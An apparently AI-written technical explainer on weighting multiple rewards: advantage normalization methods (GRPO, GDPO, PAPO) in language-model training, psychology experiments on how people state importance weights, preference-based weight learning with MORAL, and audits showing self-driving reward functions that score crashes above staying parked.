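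*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents for caregiving, notes that under GDPO an answer that violates a safety rule can still have a positive advantage if it does well on other rewards. This can also happen with an ordinary weighted sum, but there the designer fixes the penalty. Under GDPO, the penalty depends on how many answers in the group violate the rule. In a group of ten, with a weight of 1, a violation lowers an answer's total advantage by 3.2 when it is the only one, but by 1.9 when half the answers violate the rule.

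GDPO can also magnify noise in continuous rewards. If a judge's fluency scores differ by only 0.01 within a group, mostly through noise, those differences end up mattering as much as real differences in correctness. Programs usually add a small constant to the divisor. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on this constant for rewards that hardly vary, but the constant helps only if it is large compared with the noise.

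The paper also describes a corresponding weakness of GRPO. When two rewards conflict, their sum can be almost constant even though each varies widely. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5 and their correlation is −0.98, the sum has a standard deviation of only 0.1. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which turns small differences in the sum into large advantages.

### The weight sweep

Liu and colleagues tested whether a developer can control a model's behaviour by changing the reward weights. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained the 7-billion-parameter model with four different length weights. Each cell gives the percentage for GRPO, then GDPO. The first six columns after the weight show the share of answers longer than 4,000 tokens.

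| Length weight | MATH | AIME | AMC | Minerva | Olympiad | Average | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 2.1 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 1.1 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 68.3 / 68.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 2.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 1.5 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 67.8 / 68.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 2.3 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 1.1 | 0.9 / 0.5 | 68.7 / 68.6 |
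| 0.25 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 4.9 / 3.9 | 0.6 / 1.4 | 1.9 / 1.1 | 2.4 / 1.3 | 2.1 / 1.6 | 68.8 / 69.3 |

Before training, 54.2% of answers were too long on average, and 85.6% were on AIME. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of answers that were too long after training. Lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect, but the average share was still about 2%. AIME accuracy under GRPO rose as the weight fell, from 50.2% at a weight of 1 to 51.2% at 0.75, 52.1% at 0.5 and 53.3% at 0.25.

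Liu and colleagues conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than another. But reading the weights as exchange rates also predicts much of this result. With a length weight of 0.25, bringing four answers under the limit adds as much reward as one correct answer. GRPO's results on AIME give an estimate of the actual trade-off. The most permissive run in the study, from the second sweep below, had 51.2% length violations and 56.8% accuracy, while the run with a length weight of 1 had 2.1% and 50.2%. Violations were therefore 49.1 points lower and accuracy 6.6 points lower, or about 0.13 correct answers lost per answer brought under the limit.

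If the training problems were similar, shortening answers was worthwhile on average at every weight in the sweep. The designer would have needed to try weights around 0.1 to see a large change. At 0.25, the reward would favour a long answer only on problems where shortening lowers accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. Such problems are likely to be hard, and the violations increased most on AIME.

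### Paying the length reward only for correct answers

In a second sweep, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. With $r_c$ for correctness, $r_l$ for length and $w$ for the length weight, the total becomes

$$r_c + w\,r_c\,r_l = r_c\,(1 + w\,r_l)$$

A wrong answer now scores 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer $1+w$, so a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one for any positive weight $w$.

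| Length weight | MATH | AIME | AMC | Minerva | Olympiad | Average | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 / 1.4 | 29.2 / 12.3 | 8.6 / 3.8 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 10.3 / 6.2 | 10.7 / 4.9 | 68.3 / 70.4 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 / 2.8 | 38.3 / 31.9 | 11.2 / 10.3 | 5.7 / 2.6 | 14.3 / 12.8 | 14.6 / 12.1 | 70.0 / 70.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 / 3.1 | 43.8 / 32.1 | 13.6 / 9.3 | 7.1 / 3.9 | 17.2 / 13.3 | 17.1 / 12.3 | 70.4 / 70.8 |
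| 0.25 | 6.4 / 5.1 | 51.2 / 32.8 | 18.2 / 11.2 | 6.5 / 5.1 | 18.8 / 14.6 | 20.2 / 13.8 | 70.6 / 71.2 |

Average violations now rise each time the weight falls. The increases are more even under GRPO than under GDPO, where most of the change comes between 1 and 0.75. On AIME, for example, violations under GDPO rise from 12.3% to 31.9% and then hardly change. The more even pattern under GRPO is consistent with its keeping the ratio between the rewards constant within each group, although one sweep can't establish the cause. GDPO had higher accuracy than GRPO at every weight.

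Conditioning the reward also changes what the weight means. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time with long answers and 10% of the time with short ones. With the original reward and a weight of 0.5, short answers score 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 on average and long ones 0.4, so training favours short answers. With the conditioned reward, short answers score 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 and long ones still score 0.4, so training favours long answers. With this reward and a weight of 0.5, short answers score at least as well as long ones if they are at least two thirds as accurate.

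### Reward difficulty

The sweep's range can't fully explain why the length reward so easily took priority over correctness. Both methods reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, faster under GDPO than under GRPO, but under GRPO it fell again after about 400 steps.

Both rewards run from 0 to 1, so a difference in units can't explain this. Liu and colleagues attribute it to difficulty, since the model can learn to write less much sooner than it can learn to solve harder problems.

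A larger weight may not fix this, partly because every answer in a group can be wrong. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains no correct one about 72% of the time. Correctness then has no effect on the advantages, however large its weight, so any update comes from length alone. Normalizing each reward separately doesn't help, because correctness doesn't vary within the group. The conditioned reward avoids the problem by giving every answer in such a group a score of 0, so the group has no effect.

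Scale and difficulty therefore need different remedies. A mistake in scale changes which policy has the highest weighted sum, so the designer can correct it by changing the weight, but not by training for longer. Difficulty affects how quickly training improves each objective, so longer training or easier problems may be enough to overcome it, unless the model has by then stopped writing the long answers that hard problems require.

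### Keeping correct answers ahead

Conditioning discards some information, because it treats all wrong answers alike. In October 2026, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, proposed an alternative called PAPO. The designer names a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as length. PAPO normalizes both within the group and compares their signs. If the two advantages agree, it adds them:

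$$A = A_{\text{pri}} + \alpha A_{\text{aux}}$$

If they conflict, the auxiliary advantage can only shrink the primary one:

$$A = A_{\text{pri}}\left[1 - \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}| + \epsilon}\right)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the auxiliary weight and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The bracket is always positive, so the result keeps the sign of the primary advantage. An answer that is better than average on the primary reward therefore always ranks above one that is worse than average.

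In the earlier group of eight, with equal weights, the methods compare as follows.

| Answer | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step | PAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and short (3 answers) | 1.21 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Correct but long (1 answer) | −0.72 | −1.54 | −0.19 |
| Wrong but short (4 answers) | −0.72 | −0.58 | −0.84 |

PAPO ranks the long correct answer above the wrong ones. That answer's advantage is still negative because PAPO normalizes the combined values again, so training makes the answer slightly less likely. The guarantee covers only the order of the answers. In addition, $\alpha$ is no longer easy to interpret as an exchange rate.

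The guarantee also doesn't cover groups where all answers are equally correct or equally wrong. The primary advantage is then 0 and the formula leaves the auxiliary reward at full strength, so the model can still learn from hard problems to write short wrong answers.

Yuan and colleagues tested PAPO on Qwen3-8B, with a length limit of 8,000 tokens. PAPO averaged 59.9% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for GRPO, 50.9% for GDPO and 53.4% for the model before training. It also kept more answers within the limit, 87.6% against 81.2% for GRPO and 77.6% for GDPO. Much of the accuracy gain came from two AIME exams, each of which has 30 questions but counts as much in the average as a larger benchmark. But PAPO also led on the MATH benchmark, with 89.8% against 84.4% for GRPO and 85.2% for GDPO. On a tool-use benchmark, PAPO's lead was smaller, with 89.9% against 87.7% for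 GRPO and 86.9% for GDPO.

### Tests by other researchers

The strongest results for MO-GRPO, GDPO and PAPO come from the researchers who proposed them. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues trained for no more than 500 steps. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, which reduces noise in the evaluation but doesn't show how much the results of a second training run would differ.

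Other researchers have reached conflicting results. *Two is better than one* favours normalizing each reward separately. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one reward for agreement among its answers and another for its own confidence. After 280 steps, accuracy on simple word problems was 67.2% with separate normalization and 46.5% with a normalized sum. The paper also found that the confidence reward influenced the updates 10 to 20 times as strongly as the agreement reward when the sum was normalized, but about as strongly when each reward was normalized separately. However, because the raw scales were so different, this comparison doesn't show whether separate normalization would beat a sensible fixed scale.

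Ye and colleagues also report better image captions with GDPO than with GRPO. They used three rewards, for correct details, coverage and good writing, and gave the writing reward only if the caption's length was close enough to a reference caption's.

*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result in drug design. Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to improve some properties of a molecule while keeping others stable. Before this training, the model succeeded on 33.7% of molecules. Training with GRPO on a plain average of the rewards lowered the success rate to 24.2%, and training on the sum of separately normalized rewards instead lowered it to 9.5%. They attribute both declines to the model improving easy properties and sacrificing the rest.

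A molecule succeeds here only if it meets all the requirements, but a sum can be high even when the molecule fails one of them. Replacing the sum with rules that emphasize the worst property raised the success rates to 39.7% with GRPO and 37.3% with GDPO. Converting every property to a common scale, based on how large a change matters in practice, raised them further to 48.9% and 47.0%. Changing how the properties were combined and scaled affected the success rates far more than switching between GRPO and GDPO.

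*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training runs, reports that none of four GDPO variants beat a single reward that put correctness first. According to the logs, the first variant failed because the correctness signal was diluted among five rewards. These runs are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, since one ran out of memory and another was unstable. The book recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct, as in the second sweep by Liu and colleagues, and not normalizing them alongside correctness.

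## Experiments on how people state weights

The training experiments started from weights that somebody had already chosen. Choosing weights means turning priorities into numbers, and psychologists have tested since the 1970s how well people do this. The main test is whether people adjust their weights correctly when the range of an objective changes.

### What a consistent person would do

Suppose a buyer compares three cars on gas mileage and mass. The cars get 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon. She scores each attribute from 0 for the worst car to 100 for the best and says that mileage counts twice as much as mass, so her weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Then every car's mileage doubles, to 20, 40 and 60. The mileage scores are still 0, 50 and 100, but each point now stands for twice as many miles per gallon. If a mile per gallon is worth as much to her as before, the ratio of her weights has to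 rise from 2:1 to 4:1, which makes them 4/5 and 1/5.

In general, if the range of objective $k$ becomes $T_k$ times as large and its value is linear, the new weight is

$$w_k' = \frac{T_k\,w_k}{T_1 w_1 + T_2 w_2 + \dots + T_n w_n}$$

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, gave psychology students this car problem with the original scores and weights already filled in. They asked 34 students whether the weights should change, and 24 said no. Eight moved the weights in the right direction, and five of those gave exactly 0.8 and 0.2.

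Another 35 students had to name a new ratio, after a reminder that the value of any particular mileage had presumably stayed the same. They did no better. Thirteen couldn't produce weights that added up to 1, and about two thirds of the students with usable answers lowered the weight on mileage.

The fuel economy example may have made these students look more confused than they were. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons every 100 miles, but going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. A student thinking about fuel bills therefore had a good reason to lower the weight, though this doesn't explain why 24 students wanted no change. The experimenters' scores treated every mile per gallon as equally valuable, so 4:1 was the right answer to their question, but a distance or a price would have been a clearer test.

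In an earlier experiment, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had 20 students complete two full evaluations, one of apartments and one of sites for a natural gas plant, each with five options and six attributes. The students then repeated both evaluations with a different range for one attribute. For some students, for example, the number of break-ins at the worst apartment fell from 20 a year to 15. Their instructions were to take ranges into account. Of the 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction, no better than chance, and only one was correct.

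The required changes were small, so ordinary variation between ratings could easily have hidden them. The errors also had little effect, since the student's revised weights selected a different option from the correct weights in only three of the 40 cases.

### Three ways to ask for a weight

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that the word "importance" was part of the problem. People can rank attributes by importance without seeing any options, so they may already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to adjust their weights when the options change. Keeney, quoted by Baron, called insensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake". The warning applies to any question about importance that doesn't say how much of each objective is at stake.

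Decision analysts ask for weights in three main ways. Suppose they ask the delivery robot's designer, who values a kilowatt-hour at 3 parcels.

In direct rating, a person ranks the objectives by importance, gives the least important one 10 points, gives the others multiples of that, and divides each score by the total. For a delivery robot, she needs to know only how much she cares about parcels and energy. If the question doesn't state the range of each objective, she has to assume one, and her assumptions may not match the actual robot.

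Swing weighting states the ranges:

1. She imagines a policy with the worst value on every objective, which is 10 parcels and 9 kWh.
2. She decides which objective she would first move to its best value. Going to 45 parcels gains 35 parcels, and going to 1 kWh saves 8 kWh, worth 24 parcels to her. She chooses parcels, which get 100 points.
3. She rates the other improvement against that one. Energy gets 24/35 of 100, or about 69 points.
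4. She divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.59 and 0.41.

These weights apply to range-normalized rewards and correspond to her 3 parcels per kWh. Swing weighting requires her to know both ends of each range, and the worst values can be hard to find. She also has to compare two very large changes, although her actual choice may be between neighbouring policies.

A trade-off question asks her for two options she likes equally. She might start from 10 parcels for 1 kWh and say how many parcels would make 4 kWh just as good. If she answers 19, the extra 3 kWh are worth 9 parcels. This gives the exchange rate directly, without her needing to know the worst or best policy, but she has to judge exactly when two hypothetical options are equal. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe such questions as sometimes complex, often hard to understand and seldom realistic. She also has to answer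 more than one such question if the value of a kilowatt-hour depends on how many the robot has already used.

### How much the question matters

To measure how far people adjust, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, introduced a range sensitivity index. With the odds of a weight defined as $w/(1-w)$, it is

$$\text{RSI} = \frac{\text{odds of the new weight} - \text{odds of the old weight}}{\text{odds of the consistent weight} - \text{odds of the old weight}}$$

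An index of 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. According to Monat, who reviewed this literature, the index in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments ran from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. In the car example, a person with an index of 0.34 would raise the weight on mileage from 0.667 to 0.728, when consistency required 0.8. Von Nitzsch and Weber found a smaller bias when they inferred the weights by regression than when people stated the ratios directly. Weights were no better when people gave them for a range they had in mind themselves.

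*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared the three types of question in two experiments. In the job-choice task that Baron describes, starting salaries ran from $25,000 to $35,000, and vacation ran either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25 days. The second vacation range is twice as wide as the first, so it should get twice as much weight relative to salary.

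Suppose someone first gives a 10-day vacation range half the weight of the $10,000 salary range, which makes each day worth $500. The table shows how this person would answer for a 20-day range, based on the sensitivities Monat reports for Fischer's study.

| Type of question | Range sensitivity | Weight of 20 days relative to salary | Implied value of a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct rating | 0.12 | 0.56 | $280 |
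| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.81 | $405 |
| Trade-off | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.82 to 0.89 | $408 to $445 |
| Full consistency | 1 | 1 | $500 |

With direct rating, adding jobs with very long or very short vacations to the list cuts the implied value of a day of vacation by almost half. Fischer's explanation is that people take ranges into account to the extent that the question makes them compare amounts of one attribute with amounts of another. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* later found the same ordering, with swing and trade-off weights significantly more sensitive to range than direct ratings. They were also more sensitive than weights from the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method based on pairwise judgements.

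Trade-off questions have biases too. In Fischer's experiments, they produced a higher weight for the most important attribute than the other two methods did. People also respond too little to quantity when they name a price. Baron cites a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips in which people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 than for one that prevented 4. If someone would pay $100 for the less effective device, they would pay $120 for the other, so the price for each injury prevented per 100,000 would fall from $25 to $10.

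The overall size of the numbers also affects the weights people state. Baron asked 53 people how much more they would pay to buy something at a store that was an hour closer. The average was about $16 for a $90 CD player and $29 for a $270 television, although both saved an hour of driving. When Baron asked how long people would travel to save $20 on the CD player, their answers implied almost $40 per hour. A robot designer who thinks in percentages could make the same mistake and value a kilowatt-hour differently for a large robot than for a small one.

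### A dispute about swing weights

*Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (Weber and Borcherding, 1993) reviewed these experiments and, by Monat's account, advised analysts to stop using methods that rely on judgements of importance. Monat disagrees with this advice and argues that, if people don't adjust their weights when the range changes, analysts should keep those importance weights and fix the ends of each scale in advance, as in the car example from the section on normalization.

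In one test, 42 students and staff compared three cars priced at $22,900, $23,000 and $23,100. The cheapest was equal to or slightly worse than the $23,000 car on everything but price. With importance weights and scales whose ends the participants chose, all 42 ranked the $23,000 car above the cheapest. With swing weights, six ranked the cheapest above the $23,000 car. In a similar test with televisions, about 23% of the rankings by swing weight put the cheapest set above a slightly better one, compared with none by importance weight. With electric guitars, the two methods did about equally well.

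In Monat's data, the swing weights went wrong because the car buyers for whom the two methods disagreed gave price nearly the same weight for a $200 difference as for a $10,000 one. Their median weight on price was 0.36 when the scale covered $10,000 and 0.33 when it covered $200. If they had kept the exchange rates that their importance weights implied, the weight would have fallen to about 0.04.

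Monat's results are good evidence that swing weighting can fail when an important objective hardly varies. They are weaker evidence for Monat's alternative, because Monat deliberately chose such cases and counted every preference for the cheaper car as an error, even though someone can reasonably prefer $100 to one more mile per gallon and a slightly better style. The alternative also works only if people have the stated ends of the scale in mind when they judge importance, which Monat calls a hypothesis for future work.

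### From car buyers to reward designers

The subjects in these experiments were mostly students, and they judged consumer goods, jobs or industrial plant sites. Von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding had 200 people weigh the attributes of nuclear waste sites, which is closer to a technical decision. But none of these subjects had to predict how an agent would behave under the weights they gave.

A reward designer is probably better at algebra than most of the students, and she can train an agent and look at the result. But she often sets the weights before she knows the range of any objective, whereas the students were shown the ranges. Their results make it doubtful that telling a designer to "consider the ranges" is enough, but they don't measure how far off her weights would be.

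The robot's designer can also use the formula above to adjust her weights. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe a study of nuclear waste disposal by Otway and Edwards, in which experts had given weights for much wider ranges than those of the actual sites. Otway and Edwards recalculated the weights with the formula instead of asking the experts to judge again. If the designer records the ranges she had in mind when she set her weights, anyone can recalculate them the same way once the actual ranges are known from training.

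Another remedy is to ask for the same exchange rate in two ways and show the person any contradiction. Baron reports a study of health judgements in which people raised no serious objections to resolving such contradictions, and different measures of the same value agreed better afterwards.

### Equal weights as a default

If stated weights are this unreliable, a designer might prefer to weight every objective equally. The argument for equal weights comes from statistics, where researchers found that predictions hardly depend on the weights as long as the predictors are positively correlated. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) examines whether this also holds for choices among options.

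Let two attributes have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ across the options, and let the true weight on one of them be $w$. The correlation between the true scores and the scores with equal weights is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1+\rho)/2}{1 - 2(1-\rho)\,w(1-w)}}$$

If the attributes are uncorrelated and $w$ is 0.75, the correlation between the equally weighted sum and the sum with weights $w$ and $1-w$ is 0.89, so equal weights do well. But the options worth considering lie on the Pareto front, where the attributes are negatively correlated. On a quarter-circle front, the correlation between attributes, $\rho$, is about −0.93, and the correlation between the two sums falls to about 0.35. For the delivery robot's five policies, the correlation between parcels and energy savings is −0.83.

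A designer who needs only one policy cares less about the correlation than about how good the chosen policy is. On the quarter circle with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights select a point worth 90% of the best one, and swapping the two weights selects a point worth 60%. If the true weight on one objective is above 0.71, ignoring the other objective works better than weighting the two equally.

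How much equal weights lose depends heavily on the shape of the front. They never lose more than about 8% on a front that bulges almost into the corner, but on a nearly straight one they lose 11% even when the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and up to 47% when the true weights are more extreme.

McClelland found that getting the order of the weights right prevents most of the loss. In an example with 24 cars and 11 attributes, equal weights selected a car that scored 59 points under the Automobile Club of Southern California's weights, while the best car scored 68. Weights based only on rank, from 11 for the most important attribute to 1 for the least, selected the best car.

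These percentages assume that each attribute runs from 0 to 1, which means the designer has normalized the ranges before setting the weights. They don't apply if she puts equal weights on raw parcels and watt-hours. For the robot, equal weights on normalized ranges imply an exchange rate of 4.4 parcels per kWh and select C. Choosing C loses nothing if the true rate is 3. If the true rate is 1, D is the best policy, and C is worth 95% as much on McClelland's measure.

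As with the radar purchase, the effect of equal weights also depends on how finely the designer divides her objectives. Splitting an objective should leave its total weight unchanged. Suppose that under every policy, half of the robot's energy goes into driving and half into lifting, and the designer lists the two as separate objectives. After range normalization, each gets the same scores as total energy did. Equal weights on the three objectives therefore give energy 2/3 of the total weight instead of 1/2. A kilowatt-hour is now worth 8.75 parcels, and B replaces C.

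Rank weights have the same weakness. If parcels matter most, the split lowers their weight from 2/3 to 1/2, although the designer's opinion of parcels has not changed. To catch this, she can add up the weights of the parts and check whether she would give that total to the whole.

### Learning weights from comparisons

A designer can also avoid stating weights by choosing between examples of behaviour and letting a program infer the weights that would explain her choices. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach for an agent that has to combine the norms of several experts. A program first learns a reward function for each expert from demonstrations, by training the function to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The designer can add a reward she wrote herself, and the program then has to find the weights for the sum of these rewards.

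It starts with a probability distribution over possible weights, in which all non-negative weight vectors of length 1 or less are equally likely. It then repeats these steps:

1. It trains the agent for a while on the average weights under the current distribution.
2. From the agent's recent behaviour, it picks a pair of episodes for which either answer should rule out many possible weights.
3. A person chooses the better episode.
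4. It multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the probability that someone with those weights would have given that answer, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

For the fourth step, Peschl and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, with the weighted sum of an episode's rewards as its score.

Suppose the robot's weights can only be 0.25 on parcels and 0.75 on energy, or 0.1 and 0.9, and that both pairs are equally likely at first. Under the first pair, 1 kWh counts as much as 3 parcels, and under the second, as much as 9. The designer compares a shift under B with a shift under C, which delivers 10 more parcels but uses 2 more kWh, and she prefers C. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, C scores 1 point higher than B, and she would choose it 73% of the time. With 0.1 and 0.9, C scores 0.8 points lower, and she would choose it 31% of the time. Her choice therefore raises the probability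 of the first pair from 50% to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.31), or 70%.

Multiplying both rewards by 10 changes the differences to 10 and −8 points, and the same answer then raises the probability to 99.97%. If she misclicked, the program would need strong evidence to correct its estimate.

Peschl and colleagues' method learns the weights, which makes it less dependent on the relative scales of the rewards. They still had to normalize the rewards, because the rewards' absolute size determines how much the program infers from one answer, and learned rewards have no natural unit. They divided each learned reward by the absolute value of the return that an agent earned on it after learning to imitate the corresponding expert.

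The experiments tested the method in two grid worlds. In the smaller one, an agent had 75 time steps to rescue six people and fight a fire. Each comparison favoured the episode with more people rescued or, if those were tied, the one with more time spent on the fire. After 25 comparisons, the agent rescued 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps on the fire. An agent that learned one reward from comparisons alone rescued 5.62 people and spent 12 steps on the fire, even after 1,000 comparisons. But this second agent lacked the demonstrations and the hand-written reward for fighting the fire that the first one had, so the better result didn't come from the 25 comparisons alone.

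In the larger world, the agent delivered packages, helped people and cleaned tiles. In each comparison, the preferred episode was the one closer to a target mix, such as three deliveries for every one person helped and one tile cleaned. After 25 comparisons, the agent nearly matched the mix for most targets. A user can therefore specify the result they want without choosing the weights, which the program sets.

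Another test used hostile answers, which always favoured breaking more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because both experts had avoided vases and the weights couldn't be negative. This is reassuring if the experts are right, but it also means that the agent can only learn preferences that a non-negative combination of its rewards can express, however many comparisons it gets.

A computer gave all the answers in these experiments. Peschl and colleagues expect people to be less consistent, so they replaced some answers with random ones. With 10% random answers, the agents matched their targets much worse. Carefully chosen comparisons with 30% random answers still did slightly better than randomly chosen comparisons with no random answers.

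But human errors may not be random. Baron and Beattie had people rate whole options and found that the exchange rates implied by the ratings mostly stayed the same when the range changed, as they should. Mellers and Cooke found that the rates did change with the range for apartments that differed in attributes such as distance to campus. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which price increases that widened the range of prices led people to buy more. It estimates that changing the available options could raise what the average participant would pay by around 17%. A dollar apparently counts for less when prices vary more, as it would in a program that normalizes by range and keeps the weights fixed.

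This could matter for a method like MORAL, because the pairs come from the agent's recent behaviour. The two shifts in a pair might differ by 30 parcels early in training and by only 4 later. If a person's exchange rate depends on the range of outcomes she has been seeing, her early and late answers reflect different weights, but the program combines them as if the weights were the same.

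## Audits of reward functions and reports from practice

Designers who can't state reliable weights still have to put some numbers in the code. Once they publish those numbers, anyone can work out the implied trade-offs and ask whether people would accept them.

### How an audit recovers the exchange rate

An auditor looks for two outcomes that the reward function scores equally. If the delivery robot has equal weights on parcels and kilowatt-hours, delivering 40 parcels for 4 kWh scores the same as delivering 41 for 5 kWh. The auditor can ask the owner whether one more parcel is worth another kilowatt-hour. The owner can answer without thinking about weights. Because the question states the amounts, it also avoids the insensitivity to ranges that affects direct ratings of importance.

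For rare accidents, the auditor compares a safe outcome with a gamble that ends well with probability $p$ and in a crash otherwise. The two score equally when

$$G_{\text{safe}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{G_{\text{safe}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

where $G$ is the total reward. This $p$ is called the indifference point. An agent that maximizes reward takes the gamble whenever its chance of success is higher than $p$.

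In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues applied this test to self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward of three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible.

### One calculation in full

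One of the nine reward functions comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. The car gets 1 point for reaching the other side, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 for every 0.2-second step. If we read the weights as measures of importance, safety seems to matter ten times as much as success.

Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing is about 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps. An attempt ends after 20 seconds, or 100 steps.

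| Trip | Calculation | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
| Parked | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |

The indifference point is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. A car that crashes on one crossing in seven therefore scores higher on average than a car that never sets off. At the indifference point, the car completes about five crossings per crash and crashes every 110 metres.

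The same arithmetic gives the penalty the designers would have needed. If the car completes $n$ crossings for each crash and the collision penalty is $C$, these trips score $0.8n - 0.1 - C$ in total. Staying parked every time scores $-(n+1)$. The two are equal when

$$C = 1.8\,n + 0.9$$

The auditors estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 has a collision roughly every 2,000 km, or once in about 100,000 crossings. The penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 for any driving worse than that to score lower than staying parked.

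The result also depends on the time limit. When something blocked the car's view of the intersection, attempts could last 60 seconds, so the car lost 3 points instead of 1 by staying parked. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, staying parked scores higher only if the car crashes more than once per 1.9 completed crossings. With the same weights, the reward function therefore allows more risk when the car can see less.

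Knox and colleagues left out discounting, which they regard as part of the training method rather than the task. Applying the paper's discount factor of 0.99 at every step raises the figure from five completed crossings per crash to about 6.7, so the omission doesn't explain the result.

### The other reward functions

Seven of the nine reward functions scored crashing halfway higher than staying parked. The table shows why for five of them, which come from papers by Chen, Liang, Min, Toromanoff, Wang and their colleagues. It uses the auditors' assumptions about speed and ignores separate penalties for leaving the lane.

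| Paper | Collision penalty | Reward per second of normal driving | Driving time that makes up for a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen | 10 | 49 | 0.2 seconds |
| Liang | 100 | 600 | 0.2 seconds |
| Min | 10 | 30 | 0.3 seconds |
| Toromanoff | 1 | 10 | 0.1 seconds |
| Wang | 50 | 7.5 | 6.7 seconds |

The collision penalties look large next to the other numbers in the code because the car receives them once, while it receives the driving reward many times per second.

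The other two functions ranked the trips correctly but allowed far too many crashes. The stricter one, which is for driving through crowds, has its indifference point at about one collision per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate estimated for the drunk teenager. It subtracts 1 point per second and about 2,300 points for hitting a pedestrian at walking pace, so that collision counts as much as 39 minutes of delay.

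All nine functions give a completed trip the highest score. A crash ends the trip, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the route and also incurs the penalty. This gives it a reason to avoid collisions even when the penalty is tiny. The low penalty matters when the car must decide how much risk to take to make progress, or whether to drive at all.

One of the seven failures comes from *CARLA* (2017), which introduced a widely used driving simulator. Its reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and multiplies collision damage by −0.00002. Knox and colleagues assumed that damage runs from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car lowers the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. But the simulator's documentation lists collision intensity in kilogram-metres per second. If the reward used that unit, a 1,500 kg car that hit a wall at 60 km/h would lose 0.5 points, equivalent to half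 a metre of progress. The two penalties differ by a factor of 25,000, but under either reading the crash halfway scores about 500 points and staying parked scores 0.

The paper suggests that a "large negative reward" could explain why its agent hit pedestrians less often than the other systems in most tests. On either reading, the collision term was small compared with the reward for a few metres of driving, so losing the reward for the rest of the trip was probably the stronger deterrent.

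Knox and colleagues had to guess some speeds and route lengths for their audit, and one of the seven failures came from a racing game, where they say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply. The accident figures for human drivers count only collisions reported to the police, which makes people look safer than they would in a simulator. These problems are small compared with a 2,000-fold gap. But the audit covers nine research prototypes, chosen from papers published by 2020, so its failure rate is weak evidence about reward functions in general or those in commercial cars.

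*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric for how well a reward function's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. The paper notes that the metric may mislead designers if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

### Published weights and the reasons for them

Designers may set a low collision penalty to help the car learn, so a low penalty doesn't show that they cared little about collisions. An untrained car crashes often, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a car that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

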